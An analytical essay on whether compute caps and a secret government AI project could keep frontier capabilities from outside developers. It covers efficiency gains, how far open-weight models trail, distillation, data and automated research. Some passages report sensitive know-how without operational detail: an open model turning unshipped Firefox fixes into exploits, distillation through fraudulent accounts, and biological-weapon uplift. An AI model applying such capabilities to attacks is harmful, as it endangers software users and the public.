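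A future improvement could still favor developers with larger training budgets. Suppose a new method scales as the Transformer did, but only breaks even with current methods at 10^21 operations. A developer using 10^18 operations would have no reason to adopt it. A developer using 10^24 would get a tenfold gain, enough to match models trained with 10^25 operations using current methods. A government project using 10^27 would get a hundredfold gain. The developer using 10^24 would get closer to what the government project could have achieved with current methods, but the project's lead would grow.

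The slower rates lengthen the wait most for the smallest machines. The estimate that a gaming card would need 9.8 years to reach a capability that first took 10^26 operations assumed that efficiency triples each year. If efficiency only doubles each year, the wait is 15.6 years, and at the speedrun's rate of 1.6 times a year, it is 23 years. Barnett's extreme case, in which a catastrophically dangerous model is trained on one such card, could therefore be decades away even if developers with 10^24 operations catch up within a few years.

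## Whether outside developers catch up or only reach old levels

The waiting times in the earlier sections end when an outside developer can match a model that already exists. By then, developers with more compute will have used the same better methods to train a stronger model. Premise 5 is that reaching the earlier frontier is still enough to defeat the exclusion.

### The access effect and the performance effect

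Pilz and colleagues plot a model's performance against the money its developer spends on compute. When efficiency improves, the curve shifts to the left, so a given level of performance costs less, which is the access effect described earlier. The curve also shifts upwards, and this performance effect gives every developer, including the largest, a better model for the same money.

One illustration uses a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual, each with a fixed budget. At first, none of them can train a model with a particular new capability. As efficiency improves, the investor becomes able to do so first, then the company, and finally the individual. By then, the investor and the company can train much more capable models.

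The same thing happens with two developers under a cap on operations. Suppose developer A trains with 10^26 operations and developer B with 10^24, and the compute needed for any capability falls threefold a year for both. The table shows how many operations each developer would have needed to reach the same capability with the methods of year 0.

| Years | Developer B | Developer A |
|---|---|---|
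| 0 | 10^24 | 10^26 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^26 |
| 4.2 | 10^26 | 10^28 |
| 8.4 | 10^28 | 10^30 |

B reaches A's starting level after 4.2 years, as the waiting-time formula predicts, but A still has 100 times as much compute. B stays 4.2 years behind as long as that ratio and the rate of efficiency gains hold. The capability formula in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, S = k × ln(F) + b, also gives a constant gap. Better methods raise b equally for both developers, so their scores stay k × ln(100), or about 0.77 units, apart.

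In practice the leaders' budgets grow. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute grows fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, though this includes the cost of running models. If A's training compute grew fourfold a year while a cap held B at 10^24, B would still reach A's starting level after 4.2 years, but A would then have about 33,000 times B's compute. After 8.4 years B would be 6.5 years behind. If B's compute could grow as fast as A's, B would stay only 1.9 years behind. Much of a cap's effect on the lead therefore comes from stopping the follower's growth.

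### Keeping a lead or keeping a capability

The government may want its project to have better models than anyone else, perhaps for military advantage. B reaching the level of 10^26 operations doesn't prevent that, because A will have improved further by then. The project keeps its lead as long as it also benefits from efficiency gains and better performance is still worth having. Premise 5 is therefore false for this purpose, at least in the simple case.

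But if the government wants to keep a particular capability from everyone else, such as help with making a biological weapon, A's later progress doesn't take it away from B. For that purpose premise 5 is true. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that for some dangerous capabilities, most of the harm becomes possible once a model crosses a fixed threshold, and further improvement matters much less. Compute controls can then delay a rival's access but can't prevent it permanently.

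Some dangers can keep growing with AI capability, as attackers become able to hit more targets, act faster and adapt better to defenders. A government worried mainly about those dangers would still gain something from staying ahead.

A few dangerous capabilities may never have required a frontier-sized training run. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 operations to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took in the same year. The eight-chip server described earlier could do that many in about nine hours. Similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon, and limits on large training runs would not cover them.

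### Using a lead for defence

A lead can also help to contain a capability that others already have. The owner of the stronger model can use it to look for software vulnerabilities and repair them before weaker models find them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the wait before outsiders catch up as time to prepare.

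But even when defenders find a flaw first, users remain exposed until the fix reaches them. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a test of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on Firefox security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. The model turned the fixes into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

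People disagree about who gains when such models spread. Clem Delangue, head of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions. Papadatos, also quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, replies that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. The reply seems stronger where defenders are slow to install security fixes, a problem that a better model doesn't solve by itself.

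Biology may favour the attacker even more. Pilz and colleagues note that a very capable protein model might still fail to find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. They suggest controls outside AI, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. If a government can't defend against a capability, its project's lead offers little protection once outsiders have that capability.

### Ceilings and contests that a small edge decides

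The lead can shrink if a task has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and later improvements hardly mattered. Pilz and colleagues call the ceiling technical when the model has learned all it can from its data, and practical when the model still improves but users no longer benefit. In either case, the leader gains little from the performance effect, while the access effect continues to help everyone else. In chess, a computer's victory over Garry Kasparov was once a surprise, but Fogelson and colleagues observe that a cheap smartphone can now beat a world champion.

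Commercial leaders may keep their market position even after their technical advantage disappears. They can build models into products that customers already use, or spread costs over more customers. These advantages would help a government project that sold services, but they wouldn't stop others from gaining the same capabilities.

Other activities reward whoever is slightly better. A trading firm can profit from a tiny advantage in speed, and a lawyer needs only to beat the opposing argument. If a customer gives a whole contract to the best model, the runner-up gets nothing. A project with more compute could therefore keep winning even as the measured gap approaches zero, although a slightly worse model will win some of the time by chance. A government that expects to use its models against a rival's has more reason to value a small lead than one that only wants reliable translation or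 coding.

### The argument that small budgets converge on the leaders

In the simple model above, B never gets closer to A. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that B eventually would get closer, even if A's spending grew every year and B's didn't. The "meek" models in the title are those that developers train or run on small budgets.

Their argument starts from a scaling law for loss:

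L(C) = 1.7 + 1070 × C^−0.155

The 1.7 is loss that no amount of training removes. The rest falls as compute rises, but each further reduction takes much more compute than the last. They compare a developer that always spends $1,000 on a run, or about 10^20 operations at the start, with a leader that starts at the same point and spends about 3.6 times more each year. Both benefit from chips that deliver 1.4 times more operations per dollar each year and methods that make each operation 2.8 times more effective. Putting their figures into the formula gives these losses:

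| Years | Leader's spending | Loss, fixed budget | Loss, leader | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 2.12 | 1.92 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | 1.80 | 1.71 | 0.09 |
| 20 | $110 trillion | 1.71 | 1.70 | 0.01 |

The leader's advantage peaks after about 3.3 years and then shrinks, even though its lead in spending keeps growing. Gundlach and colleagues see the years around the peak as a chance for governments to regulate a few large developers while strong models are still rare. They conclude that restricting total compute may not be enough to stop frontier capability from spreading.

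Under a cap on operations, cheaper chips wouldn't help the small developer. With the other assumptions unchanged, the difference in loss would peak at 0.28 after 3.8 years and still be 0.16 after ten. The timing also depends on the scaling law. With the flatter law that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, the original peak comes after about ten years.

In the last row of the table, the leader spends $110 trillion on one training run, about a year of the world's economic output. Spending will stop growing at that rate long before then. In the paper's calculations, halting the growth after five years makes little difference to the gap in loss, because the leader's returns have diminished so much by then.

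A more serious difficulty is that a model can gain a skill with little change in its loss. Most of the words in a large body of text have nothing to do with arithmetic, for example, so a model that learns arithmetic may reduce its average loss only slightly. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this. They also attribute convergence to models getting closer to the same body of human text, and are unsure whether it holds for models that learn from reinforcement learning or from data they generate themselves. Leading developers now rely heavily on both.

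Their own data give only partial support. Among models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens to use, the best MMLU-Pro scores moved much closer to the best overall. But when they used parameter count as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap looked constant or growing. They call the data inconclusive.

### Why the measure decides the answer

The 2026 follow-up, which Gundlach also co-wrote, narrows the claim considerably. Fogelson and colleagues ask which measures of performance must converge when one developer's effective compute grows by a factor of b each year and another's by a smaller factor, a. They call a measure P "meek" if the difference

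P(b^t × C) − P(a^t × C)

goes to zero as t increases, for any such a and b. Otherwise they call it "mighty".

Any measure with an upper limit, such as a test scored from 0 to 100%, is meek. Both developers approach the same limit, so their scores must converge in the long run. If a measure has no limit and its growth is regular, scores converge only if it grows more slowly than log log C, where C is compute. That rate is extremely slow. A score that rises with the logarithm of compute, as the *Rosetta Stone* capability scale does, grows fast enough for the leader to keep pulling further ahead indefinitely.

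Two measures of the same skill can lead to opposite conclusions about whether outside developers catch up. If a model must get every step of a task right, and fails each step independently with probability e, the longest task it completes half the time has about ln(2)/e steps. Under the scaling law that Fogelson and colleagues use, halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much compute, so A, with a hundred times B's compute, makes roughly half as many errors.

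| Error rate per step (B, A) | Success on a ten-step task (B, A) | Longest task completed half the time (B, A) |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, 1% | 82%, 90% | 35 steps, 69 steps |
| 0.2%, 0.1% | 98%, 99% | 347 steps, 693 steps |

When better methods cut both models' error rates tenfold, the difference between them on the short task almost disappears, but A's model can still complete tasks twice as long as B's can. B's model is now nearly as dangerous as A's if a dangerous procedure has ten steps. The government keeps its full lead, however, if it wants its project to run the longest research programmes without human help.

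The convergence argument therefore adds less to the case against compute limits than its title suggests. It makes it more certain that outside developers will eventually reach a fixed level of capability, since even very small compute budgets will be enough. It threatens the leader's advantage only in fields where performance has an upper limit that matters in practice. Fogelson and colleagues expect capabilities to be concentrated in some fields and widespread in others, and they warn that the leader can pull ahead for a long time before any convergence begins.

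### How far open-weight models trail

The best record of how followers perform comes from open-weight models, because anyone can test them. Epoch AI uses an index that combines many benchmarks to compare them with closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. AISI tested hacking skills on its own set of tasks and on simulated company networks. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three periods and uses different benchmarks for each. *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) gives the judgement of a researcher who builds open models.

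| Source and subject | Date of the estimate | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, combined index since 2023 | October 2025 | 3.5 (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3) |
| Lambert, overall judgement | February 2026 | About 6 |
| Epoch AI, combined index since January 2026 | May 2026 | 4, or 6 on a stricter test |
| AISI, hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Cloutier and colleagues, work by AI agents | August 2026 | 4.8 to 6 |
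| Epoch AI, furniture assembly from photographs | September 2026 | About 7 |
| Epoch AI, hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 |

The shortest estimates of the lag depend on a generous rule. The May estimate counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of repeated statistical samples. Requiring a higher score outright raises the lag from four months to six. The gap in points suggests a similar lag of about seven months, since open models trailed by 8 points on the index and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models.

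The true lag is probably longer still. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see, plausibly because their makers tune more aggressively to the public ones. Leading companies also hold back some of their best models. All these lags are counted from a closed model's release, by which time its developer has usually had it for months. According to Cloutier and colleagues, GPT-4 finished training 218 days before it came out. A government project that never released its models would also have this extra lead time.

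Estimates conflict on whether open models are catching up faster. Cloutier and colleagues think the time they take to catch up halves in each new period, but the data cover only three periods, and the last fall, from 8.5 months to between 4.8 and 6, was less than half. Cloutier and colleagues also still prefer Anthropic's Fable 5 for their own work, although the open model Kimi K3 may score higher on their tests. AISI measured a narrower gap in hacking than the 6 to 10 months it had found for most of 2025. Lambert thinks the overall gap is steady and most likely to stay at 6 to 9 months. Epoch AI's estimate of the average gap rose from 3.5 to 4 months, but the rise is well within the first estimate's uncertainty, and the two calculations average over time differently.

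The gap has also closed completely before, in the summer of 2024, when Epoch AI rated Meta's open Llama 3.1 405B level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini that September. This fits the pattern Cloutier and colleagues describe, in which a leading company jumps ahead with a new technique and others then work out how to copy it. A single average doesn't show these jumps. For late 2026, a lag of about six months seems a fair summary, though it may be longer on work that benchmarks measure badly.

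Even within one field, whether an outside developer has caught up depends on the test. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that, according to Z.ai's figures, its GLM-5.3 model beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known vulnerabilities but trailed both at developing attacks that exploit them. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, was probably the best open model for hacking at its release but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

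### How much compute the followers used

These followers used much less training compute than the leaders. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese reasoning model that rivalled OpenAI's o1 in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. Epoch gives no figure for o1, but it estimates 3.3 × 10^25 operations for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Three months after that release, an updated R1 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on the index with about an eighth of the compute.

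Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 operations, about an eleventh of a speculative estimate for GPT-5. The model came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 1.8 points lower. If efficiency triples each year, a developer with an eleventh of the compute should have been 2.2 years behind. The estimate for GPT-5 may be too high, or efficiency may be rising much faster than that. Moonshot may also have benefited from the existence of stronger models in ways the formula omits, including distillation.

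DeepSeek's models show how much a developer can improve without much more compute. Between December 2024 and December 2025, the estimated compute for its main model rose by only about a quarter, from 3.3 to 4.2 × 10^24 operations. Its score rose by 13 points, almost exactly as fast as the frontier, but that includes a one-time gain from adding reasoning training. From the updated R1 in May 2025 to DeepSeek-V3.2 that December, when both models could reason, the score rose by only about 8 points a year, compared with the frontier's average of 14. The uncertainty intervals of the two models' scores overlap, so this might be noise, but it is what we would expect if a developer with nearly fixed compute kept improving and still fell behind.

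A cap of 10^26 operations would have allowed all these open models, so it wouldn't have removed any of the competitors that trail the frontier by only a few months. MIRI's proposed cap of 10^24 would have ruled out R1, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. At an efficiency factor of 3, a developer under that cap could match DeepSeek-V3.2 about 1.3 years after its release.

### Well-funded laboratories and downloaded models

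The results of DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai are a poor guide to what a start-up or a university department could achieve. A final training run of 4 × 10^24 operations would cost about $6.5 million at March 2026 rental prices, not counting failed runs, experiments and salaries, and would take about 40 years on one eight-chip server. The six-month lag therefore applies to companies that have large clusters and experienced research teams and are free to buy more chips when they can get them.

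People with far less compute can still use the resulting advances. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks.

But the card is far too slow to train such a model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, one of the models in that comparison, took about 5.5 × 10^23 operations to train. At the speed assumed earlier for a gaming card, the same run would take roughly 275 years. The card's owner can run a model that matches last year's frontier only because a company with a large cluster trained it and published its parameters.

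## What outside developers lose if the frontier is closed to them

All the catch-up rates given so far come from a period when AI research was fairly open. Researchers publish papers, companies sell access to their best models, some laboratories give away trained parameters, and staff who change employers take their knowledge with them. A government that merged the leading American laboratories into one project could stop most of this by refusing to sell access, classifying its methods and forbidding its staff to discuss them. The compute limit would then last longer than the earlier waiting times imply, because premise 3 assumes that outside developers can obtain the methods and data behind the fall in compute.

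Closing the frontier would keep only the newest capabilities from outside developers. They could still use what is already public, including open-weight models, which trail the frontier by about six months.

In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho asks how companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute might keep up. They can invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train on text generated by the leaders' models. Gaps of this size exist; in 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A secret project would keep outsiders from training on its models' text and make its methods much harder to copy, but outsiders could still invent better methods themselves.

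### Training on a stronger model's answers

Distillation originally meant training a small model on the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model assigns to each possible next token. A looser form trains the small model on the teacher's written answers and requires only ordinary paid access to the teacher.

DeepSeek ran the best-documented experiment. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 800,000 samples from their R1 model and used them to fine-tune smaller open models, including several from Alibaba's Qwen family, without any reinforcement learning on the smaller models. The samples contain about 4 billion tokens, so one pass through them with a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 8 × 10^20 operations. The eight-chip server described earlier could perform these in under three days.

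| Model | Parameters used per token | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Easier mathematics (MATH-500) | Graduate science (GPQA Diamond) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

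The 7-billion-parameter model roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o on the science questions and scored six times as high on the competition exam. But smaller student models score lower, and the drop is much steeper on hard questions than on easy ones. The smallest model scored 33.8% on the science questions, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

The DeepSeek team also trained a model without a teacher, giving the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science. It reached 47.0% on the competition exam and 55.0% on the science questions. The distilled version of the same base model scored 26 points higher on the exam and 7 points higher on the science questions, using much less computation.

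Distillation's compute savings across a model's full range of abilities are harder to estimate. Epoch AI describes an older case in which DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Ho finds that distilling R1 cut the pre-training compute needed several-fold on the science questions and more than a hundredfold on the easier mathematics, a gap that makes him distrust results from single tests. For broader evidence he turns to Olmo 3, which beat other open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, though distillation was only one part of its training. He also notes that human voters preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. He guesses, with low confidence, that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold, and he would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the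 same broad abilities.

If the saving is fivefold, an outside developer that loses it waits 1.5 years longer if algorithmic efficiency triples each year, or 0.7 years longer if it rises tenfold each year.

A closed project would withhold new models that outsiders could distill, but R1 and its open successors would remain available. Distilling these can bring an outsider close to the best public model, but beyond that it doesn't help much. Guo and colleagues similarly conclude that going further may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. Some distillation also happens by accident. DeepSeek's base model was trained on web pages that contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, although the team denies adding such text on purpose.

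Partial secrecy may not be enough to stop distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with its Claude model, according to Defense One (2026). Ho estimates that MiniMax alone could have obtained 100 billion tokens this way, 25 times as many as the R1 experiment used. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes the US government's early response, which includes a White House memorandum on the practice and a bill that would list the companies responsible and authorise sanctions against them. But if 800,000 answers are enough to teach a model to reason, a project that sold its models to any large group of customers would probably lose much of what it wanted to protect.

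### How quickly methods spread

Outsiders have often reproduced a leader's method before the leader explained it. After DeepMind's protein model AlphaFold 2 appeared, a small academic team built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. The team knew the broad outline of DeepMind's design but not its exact architecture or training methods, which DeepMind published the same day the RoseTTAFold paper came out. RoseTTAFold performed well, but not as well as AlphaFold 2. Ho reads their scores on one accuracy measure from a protein-prediction contest as 80% and 90%, respectively.

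Reasoning models spread even faster. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, and several companies had their own reasoning models within months. DeepSeek's R1 may have taken a tenth of o1's training compute, though the figure for o1 is speculative. Ho has heard second-hand that Anthropic needed about two weeks to reproduce the basic method.

These followers didn't need OpenAI's outputs. Guo and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, before any text from o1 could have reached its training data. After about 10,000 reinforcement learning updates, the model scored 22.3% on the 2024 competition exam, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version.

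They did, however, know that someone had succeeded. Ho compares this with the four-minute mile, in that once one laboratory achieves something, others work on it because they know it can be done. A secret project could hide even that. Outsiders would have to pick from many plausible ideas without knowing which had worked, and a team that failed at first would have less reason to keep trying.

Copying has also saved followers less than one might expect. Even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, looked for savings in company accounts, reasoning that followers who can skip the leaders' failed experiments should spend a larger share of their research compute on final training runs, which produce the released models.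 That share was 9.6% at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. MiniMax's share fits the prediction, but Z.ai's is only slightly higher than OpenAI's. Without its video models, MiniMax's share also drops to about 12%, although that figure is probably too low. Both followers could read every published paper and buy access to the leaders' models, but they still spent most of their research compute on work other than final runs.

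Some techniques have stayed inside companies even under today's open conditions. Mertens and colleagues suggest that methods may spread more slowly than is often assumed. They found a 41-fold difference in efficiency between strong and weak models after allowing for the developer and the date. This variation suggests even an experienced company can't reliably repeat its own best results, so a written recipe might not be enough for an outsider.

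### Which gains came from data

Better data may have reduced the compute needed more than better learning methods have. Beren Millidge argues this from his experience in the field in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), though he admits that he gives no detailed evidence. Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same design and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3's training data included large amounts of artificial mathematics problems, code and multiple-choice questions, aimed at the skills that tests measure. Qwen3's dataset was also larger, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data quality. Millidge also notes that Scale AI and Surge AI, which prepare training data, each have revenue of around $1 billion, most of it apparently from large AI laboratories.

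He proposed an experiment that would train old and new designs on old and new data, with compute held fixed. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Han ran a small version in September 2026, described in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe and one public collection of text. They trained combinations of these with up to 10^19 operations and compared the results on ten fairly easy tests. Newer data cut the compute needed 12-fold, and newer recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Together, the newest data and recipe cut it about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year. Multiplying the two separate savings would give 44-fold, so the gains evidently overlap.

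Everything used in that experiment was public, so outsiders with no access to anyone's models could have had the whole saving in compute. At 1.57-fold a year, a developer with a hundredth of the original compute would wait about ten years to match the original result. The true rate for public methods and data could be higher, because the models were tiny and the experiment left out reasoning training, synthetic text and expert-written examples. The rate could also fall in future. Patel and Han note that most of the data collections are selections from the same crawl of the web, and there is a limit to how much anyone can gain by selecting from a fixed stock. They also suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models.

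After a closure, outsiders would still have data from the public web and the published tools for filtering it. They could also train their own models on problems with checkable answers, as DeepSeek did, and use open-weight models to generate training text.

Outside developers with enough money could also pay for expert work. Patel describes this trade in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026). Teaching a model each skill, such as turning old documents into polished files or drafting securities filings, takes at least hundreds of specialists who write examples and explain their reasoning. The industry that sells this work earns billions of dollars a year. A university department could not afford to buy it, but a compute limit doesn't stop a wealthy outsider from doing so, and a company that can't legally spend more on training might well put the money into data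 instead.

Outside developers would find private records harder to obtain. In *A Stargate for Data*, willdepue argues that only a fraction of the world's useful data is on the public internet, and that companies, universities and governments hold much of the rest. He expects spending on data to exceed $100 billion a year by 2030. A national project could draw on government records that outsiders cannot buy.

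Patel thinks open models stay within months of the leaders because anyone can distil data from a model through its public API, whereas training tricks don't spread that way. If he is right, closing the API would remove followers' main advantage. His later experiment with Han weakens this argument somewhat, because it showed large gains from data that didn't require a frontier model. But the experiment left out the recent, expensive kinds of data that followers most want to copy.

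### A tenfold gap and a fixed target

Ho concludes that invention, copying and distillation together probably don't make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. He expects distillation to narrow the gap several-fold. He sees less benefit from invention and copying because the leaders gain from them too. They read the same papers, study open models and hire researchers away from smaller laboratories. He says a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models could be an exception, and he thinks a company that wants only a few narrow capabilities can save much more compute.

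That exception for narrow capabilities is a problem for a government that fears one particular misuse. A group that wants help with one kind of laboratory work doesn't need a generally capable model, and one leaked set of answers on that subject might be enough.

Ho asks whether followers can catch up with leaders who keep improving, but Premise 3 requires only that the outsider's own methods and data keep improving. Even if the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of 1.6 a year, a developer with a tenth of the original compute can match the original result in 4.9 years. However, Ho's followers can buy access to frontier models and read about new methods, while a secret project's rivals would have to make more of the improvements themselves.

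### Inventing the gains without the leaders

Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* examines how much compute past inventions took. Barnett listed 36 pre-training improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the operations used in the original paper's experiments and recorded the speed of the hardware. He then counted how many of the improvements researchers could have made under various compute caps.

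A cap of roughly 10^21 total operations, about the compute used to train GPT-2, would still have allowed about half of the algorithmic improvements, and so would a hardware cap of eight H100s. A quarter of the improvements needed almost no operations, because they were faster ways to do the same calculation and could be checked without training a model. Some of these needed many chips at once for a short time. All the experiments in the paper that introduced the Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 operations in total, which a single H100 could now perform in little more than a day.

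A limit on training runs would hinder research less than the caps in Barnett's study. Barnett counted all the experiments behind an improvement, whereas a limit of 10^26 operations applies to one run at a time. An outsider could do as many runs below the limit as it could pay for.

Several things make the study's result less reassuring for outsiders than it looks:

- Half of the improvements may not be half of the gain, since the study doesn't measure how useful each one was.
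- It counts only the experiments that authors reported. Failed attempts and later tests at large scale could have used far more compute.
- It leaves out whatever the closed laboratories invented and kept to themselves.
- The operations behind a typical improvement, leaving aside those that needed almost none, have been growing 2.5-fold a year. On that trend the median reaches 10^24 in 2028, as much as MIRI's proposed cap would allow for a whole training run.

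But researchers short of compute would probably stop unpromising experiments earlier and look for ideas that take little compute to test. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow invention dramatically unless they are very tight.

Company budgets are evidence of a larger need for experiments. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, but only around $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data and models it never released, according to Denain and Wu. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs, so their share of computing operations is smaller than their share of spending. Still, a company would be unlikely to spend nine-tenths of its research compute budget this way if it could learn what works from a few small tests.

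Two cases show how large some tests must be. Byrnes suggests in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that DeepMind's Chinchilla correction came as late as 2022 partly because finding the error took many very large training runs. When Guo and colleagues first tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, the models began repeating themselves and hardly improved at competition mathematics, but the method began to work well at 32 billion. A laboratory that could only train the smaller sizes might have abandoned it, although a specialised 7-billion-parameter mathematics model did improve. Outsiders can now avoid part of this problem by downloading a large base model and experimenting on it.

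Outside developers would also be short of researchers. Barnett writes in his later paper that relatively few researchers can meaningfully advance the frontier. Ho reports that OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for living costs. A national project that employed most of the leading researchers would leave outsiders much less able to invent. Yet DeepSeek, with far less compute than OpenAI, developed a more efficient form of attention and the reinforcement-learning algorithm behind R1, so a shortage of researchers wouldn't necessarily stop outsiders from innovating.

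### Research by AI systems

AI systems that do AI research could change these estimates in either direction. A project with more chips and better models can run more automated researchers and test their ideas in larger experiments. In April 2026, Ho judged the advantage this gave leading companies "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", and expected that to change within a few years. The insiders' lead could then grow even if the ratio of their compute to outsiders' stayed the same.

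Outside developers mainly need a model good enough to do AI research. Barnett warns that a model able to automate this research could drive rapid progress just by running, which takes only a few GPUs. If someone released such a model openly, the shortage of researchers outside a secret project would largely disappear. The project couldn't prevent the release if the model came from abroad.

Work on data may be the easiest to automate on a small budget. Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who observed that many past improvements in data look like things an automated researcher could find by repeatedly changing the data, training a small model, and checking whether it does better. An eight-chip server that performs 10^23 operations a year could complete 10,000 training runs in that time, each as large as the biggest in Patel and Han's experiment.

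Compute would still limit what those researchers found. If the largest gains appear only in large runs, as the evidence on scale dependence suggests, automated researchers confined to small runs will miss them. Epoch AI considers this argument suggestive but the evidence for it shaky. Data could also be a limit, though Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that a shortage would slow a runaway acceleration of AI research, not stop it. If that's right, the project would benefit more than its rivals, because it has the compute to make up for missing data.

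Automated research therefore probably widens the lead, and may also bring forward the date at which outsiders reach a fixed capability.

### Laboratories abroad

An American project can't classify Chinese research. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), published in *Nature* after R1's release, describes how DeepSeek trained the model. DeepSeek also gave the public the model itself, samples of its data and the smaller distilled models. Outside developers in any country can start from these. If foreign laboratories keep publishing, they will replace part of what the American ones withhold.

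Companies that release open models may stop, since companies often change their minds about openness. Baidu dropped its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek released R1, but Alibaba now keeps its best models closed, and Meta moved away from its earlier promises and then partly back, as Ho recounts. If the United States closed its frontier, the Chinese government might decide to close China's too.

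Washington could also try to cut American outside developers off from foreign models. The administration has considered putting Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations subject to trade restrictions. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that this would effectively end US access without a licence, but that the White House wants to preserve open AI development. A listing would not affect outside developers in Paris or Bangalore, and model files already on American computers would be hard to remove.

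Closing the frontier would also slow the foreign laboratories if they depend on American models as much as the American companies allege. In its February letter to a congressional committee, OpenAI wrote that it had seen signs of continuing attempts by DeepSeek to distil its models, according to Defense One. The foreign laboratories now pass frontier methods on to everyone else. If they slowed, outside developers would have less to learn from them, while the project could still read whatever they published.

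### How far secrecy could slow the fall

No group of leading laboratories has ever closed itself off completely, so the loss to outside developers can only be roughly inferred. Mertens and colleagues found that, for one test score, company-specific techniques accounted for half of the gain on a logarithmic scale. If that holds generally, an outsider without those techniques keeps the square root of the usual gain, so a 3-fold gain becomes 1.7-fold, a 10-fold gain becomes 3.2-fold, and any given gain takes twice as long. Patel and Han got a similar result with a different method, finding that public recipes and public text alone gave a 1.57-fold gain a year.

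Neither figure exactly describes a closed frontier. Some of Patel and Han's public recipes came from companies that would be inside the project, including OpenAI, so a full closure could lower the rate further. But their models were far smaller than those an outsider could train with 10^24 operations, and better methods probably help more at that larger scale. The table starts from the cautious factor of 3 and shows how long a developer with a hundredth of the original compute would have to wait.

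| What outsiders can still use | Assumed factor a year | Wait in years |
|---|---|---|
| Everything they can use today | 3 | 4.2 |
| Public work, with foreign laboratories still publishing | 2 to 2.5 | 5.0 to 6.6 |
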